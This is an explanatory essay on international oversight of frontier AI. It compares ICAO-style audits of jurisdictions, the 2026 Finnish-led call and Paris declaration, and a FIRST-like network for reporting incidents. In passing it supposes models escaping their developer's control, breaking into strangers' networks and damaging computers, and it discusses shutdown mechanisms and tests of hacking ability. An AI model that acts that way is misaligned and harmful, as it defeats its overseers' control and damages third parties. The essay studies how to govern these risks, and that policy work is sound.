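### Auditing governments instead of companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes standards for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control, but it doesn't inspect airlines. Each state licenses its own airlines, and ICAO audits the state to check whether it has adequate laws, has enough trained inspectors and makes airlines fix their faults.

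In June 2015 ICAO published a red flag against Thailand because of serious gaps in how the country certified its airlines. ICAO couldn't ground Thai aircraft, but Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand then put its airlines through certification again, and ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017.

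In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this system to AI by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Member states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to it. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate their developers properly. National regulators would do the testing, so the international agency wouldn't need access to model weights. Rival governments might find that easier to accept than foreign inspectors.

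Japan lost very little by refusing extra flights from Bangkok, though. Few countries could do without American AI if the United States failed its audit. Customs officers also can't tell whether a downloaded Chinese model helped to design a washing machine. Auditors could find good laws and competent inspectors in a country whose developers were about to release something dangerous. ICAO's system also took decades to build. Governments signed the founding convention in 1944, and compulsory safety audits of every member began in 1999.

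### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland led a call for an international body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds. It also asks companies for compulsory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

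The call's first signatories were leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. A joint statement by 21 countries and the EU was reported a day later, but it was the same text, republished by the Dutch government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). At that point the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. By mid-October more than 30 countries supported the call, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

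The UK, France, Japan and six other states signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China and Google did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to sharing information about serious incidents. It also commits them to early warning systems that build on existing arrangements, including those in cybersecurity. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. The declaration creates no agency and leaves open whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help.

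In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves toward a narrower arrangement, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline needs no inspectors, and each government has a selfish reason to want one, because a model that escaped its developer's control could damage computers in both countries.

### From the Morris worm to FIRST

Konstantinos Komaitis considers compulsory testing essential but doubts that the next step should be a new global institution. Few public bodies can test a frontier model independently, so governments may depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those same companies. He would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it, as the internet's security teams did.

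On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began spreading between computers and disrupted perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 or so on the internet. Engineers soon worked out a fix, but many sites had disconnected themselves and couldn't receive the emails explaining it. The coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon opened within weeks, but it never became a world authority. Companies, universities and countries set up their own response teams, which communicated badly with one another during another worm attack in 1989. In 1990 the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

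FIRST now has more than 700 teams in over 100 countries. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it and check that it can handle confidential information. If a bank's team in Oslo discovers that intruders got in through a flaw in some widely used software, it can send other members a description of the flaw and the addresses the attackers used. It adds a colour from FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol:

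- Red restricts the information to the people who received it.
- Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it.
- Green lets them share it with the wider security community.
- Clear lets anyone publish it.

A team in Singapore can then search its own records for the same attackers. FIRST doesn't give either team orders or own any of their computers. It also maintains the 0-to-10 scale that much of the software industry uses to rate how serious a flaw is.

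### Would developers report their own failures?

The Oslo bank risks little by reporting a flaw in someone else's software, but a developer whose model broke into a stranger's network would be reporting on its own product and might face lawsuits and lose customers.

Suppose five developers have one incident each a year, and each report saves every other developer 2 units. If a report takes only 1 unit of staff time, a developer that takes part loses 1 and gains 4 × 2 = 8 from the others' reports. The group can then get its members to report by threatening to cut off anyone who never does. If a report costs 10 because it helps the victims sue, taking part leaves the developer 2 worse off, so it has no reason to fear expulsion. Outsiders might gain far more than 10 from the report, but the developer decides whether to send it.

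Komaitis's analogy therefore works well for attacks on developers, such as attempts to steal weights or new ways to bypass safeguards. It works much less well for a model's own misbehaviour, which is what a regulator most needs to hear about.

Even a legal duty to report incidents may not ensure that developers report them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code for programmers. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents it covers, so the case is weak evidence of concealment and better evidence that a reporting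 network needs an exact definition of an incident.

Aviation made it less risky for pilots to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for these reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could take away their licences. A network of AI institutes could collect reports in the same way, but only a government could offer to waive fines.

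FIRST's members can also act on what they learn, since the Oslo team can repair the bank's own servers. An institute in Nairobi that found a fault in Claude or Gemini could only tell Anthropic or Google and hope they fix it. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and doesn't propose to copy FIRST exactly. The network would need common testing standards, accreditation for institutes that can keep secrets, and agreed ways to get controlled access. It could still find many problems that a single regulator would miss, because a researcher in Nairobi may notice failures in local languages or public services that nobody in California thought to test.

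A loose network isn't automatically neutral, either. FIRST suspended Huawei's team in 2019 because of American export rules. In 2022 it suspended Russian and Belarusian teams, whereas ICANN refused that year to delete .ru.

### Dividing the work

The table compares the three proposals with the internet's bodies.

| | Internet bodies | National regulator | International agency | Network of institutes |
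|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Users' need to connect, plus ICANN's contracts | National law | A treaty, perhaps backed by limits on trade or chips | The usefulness of shared methods and results |
| Access to unreleased models | Not needed | Compulsory, if the law provides for it | Whatever member states allow | Whatever developers or national laws allow |
| Speed | Often years for a standard | Potentially days for an emergency order, once there is a law | Years or decades to set up | Under two years for the first common guidance |
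| China | Takes part | Has its own rules and regulator | Must join for the agency to work | Outside the existing network |
| Countries without frontier developers | Can take part, if they can spare the experts | Can regulate use at home, but have little hold over foreign developers | Would have a formal say | Can test models in local conditions |

Aviation relies on several institutions rather than one. ICAO writes the international standards, national authorities enforce them, and NASA collects confidential safety reports in the United States. AI oversight could be divided similarly. The network of institutes could write a test of models' hacking ability, and national regulators could require developers to run it.

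The regulators wouldn't have to agree on a pass mark. An American regulator might block any model that completed more than 10 of 40 practice break-ins, while a British one allowed only 5. Each could still accept a result from the other's laboratory, so a developer would have to take the test only once. Developers would have a reason to want a common test even if they disliked both limits. China's regulator could also use the published test without joining the network or showing a Chinese company's weights to foreigners.

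An international agency could later audit the regulators, as ICAO does, but the regulators would have to exist first. The network of institutes also needs them, because without a legal right of access its members can test closed models before release only when the developers agree.
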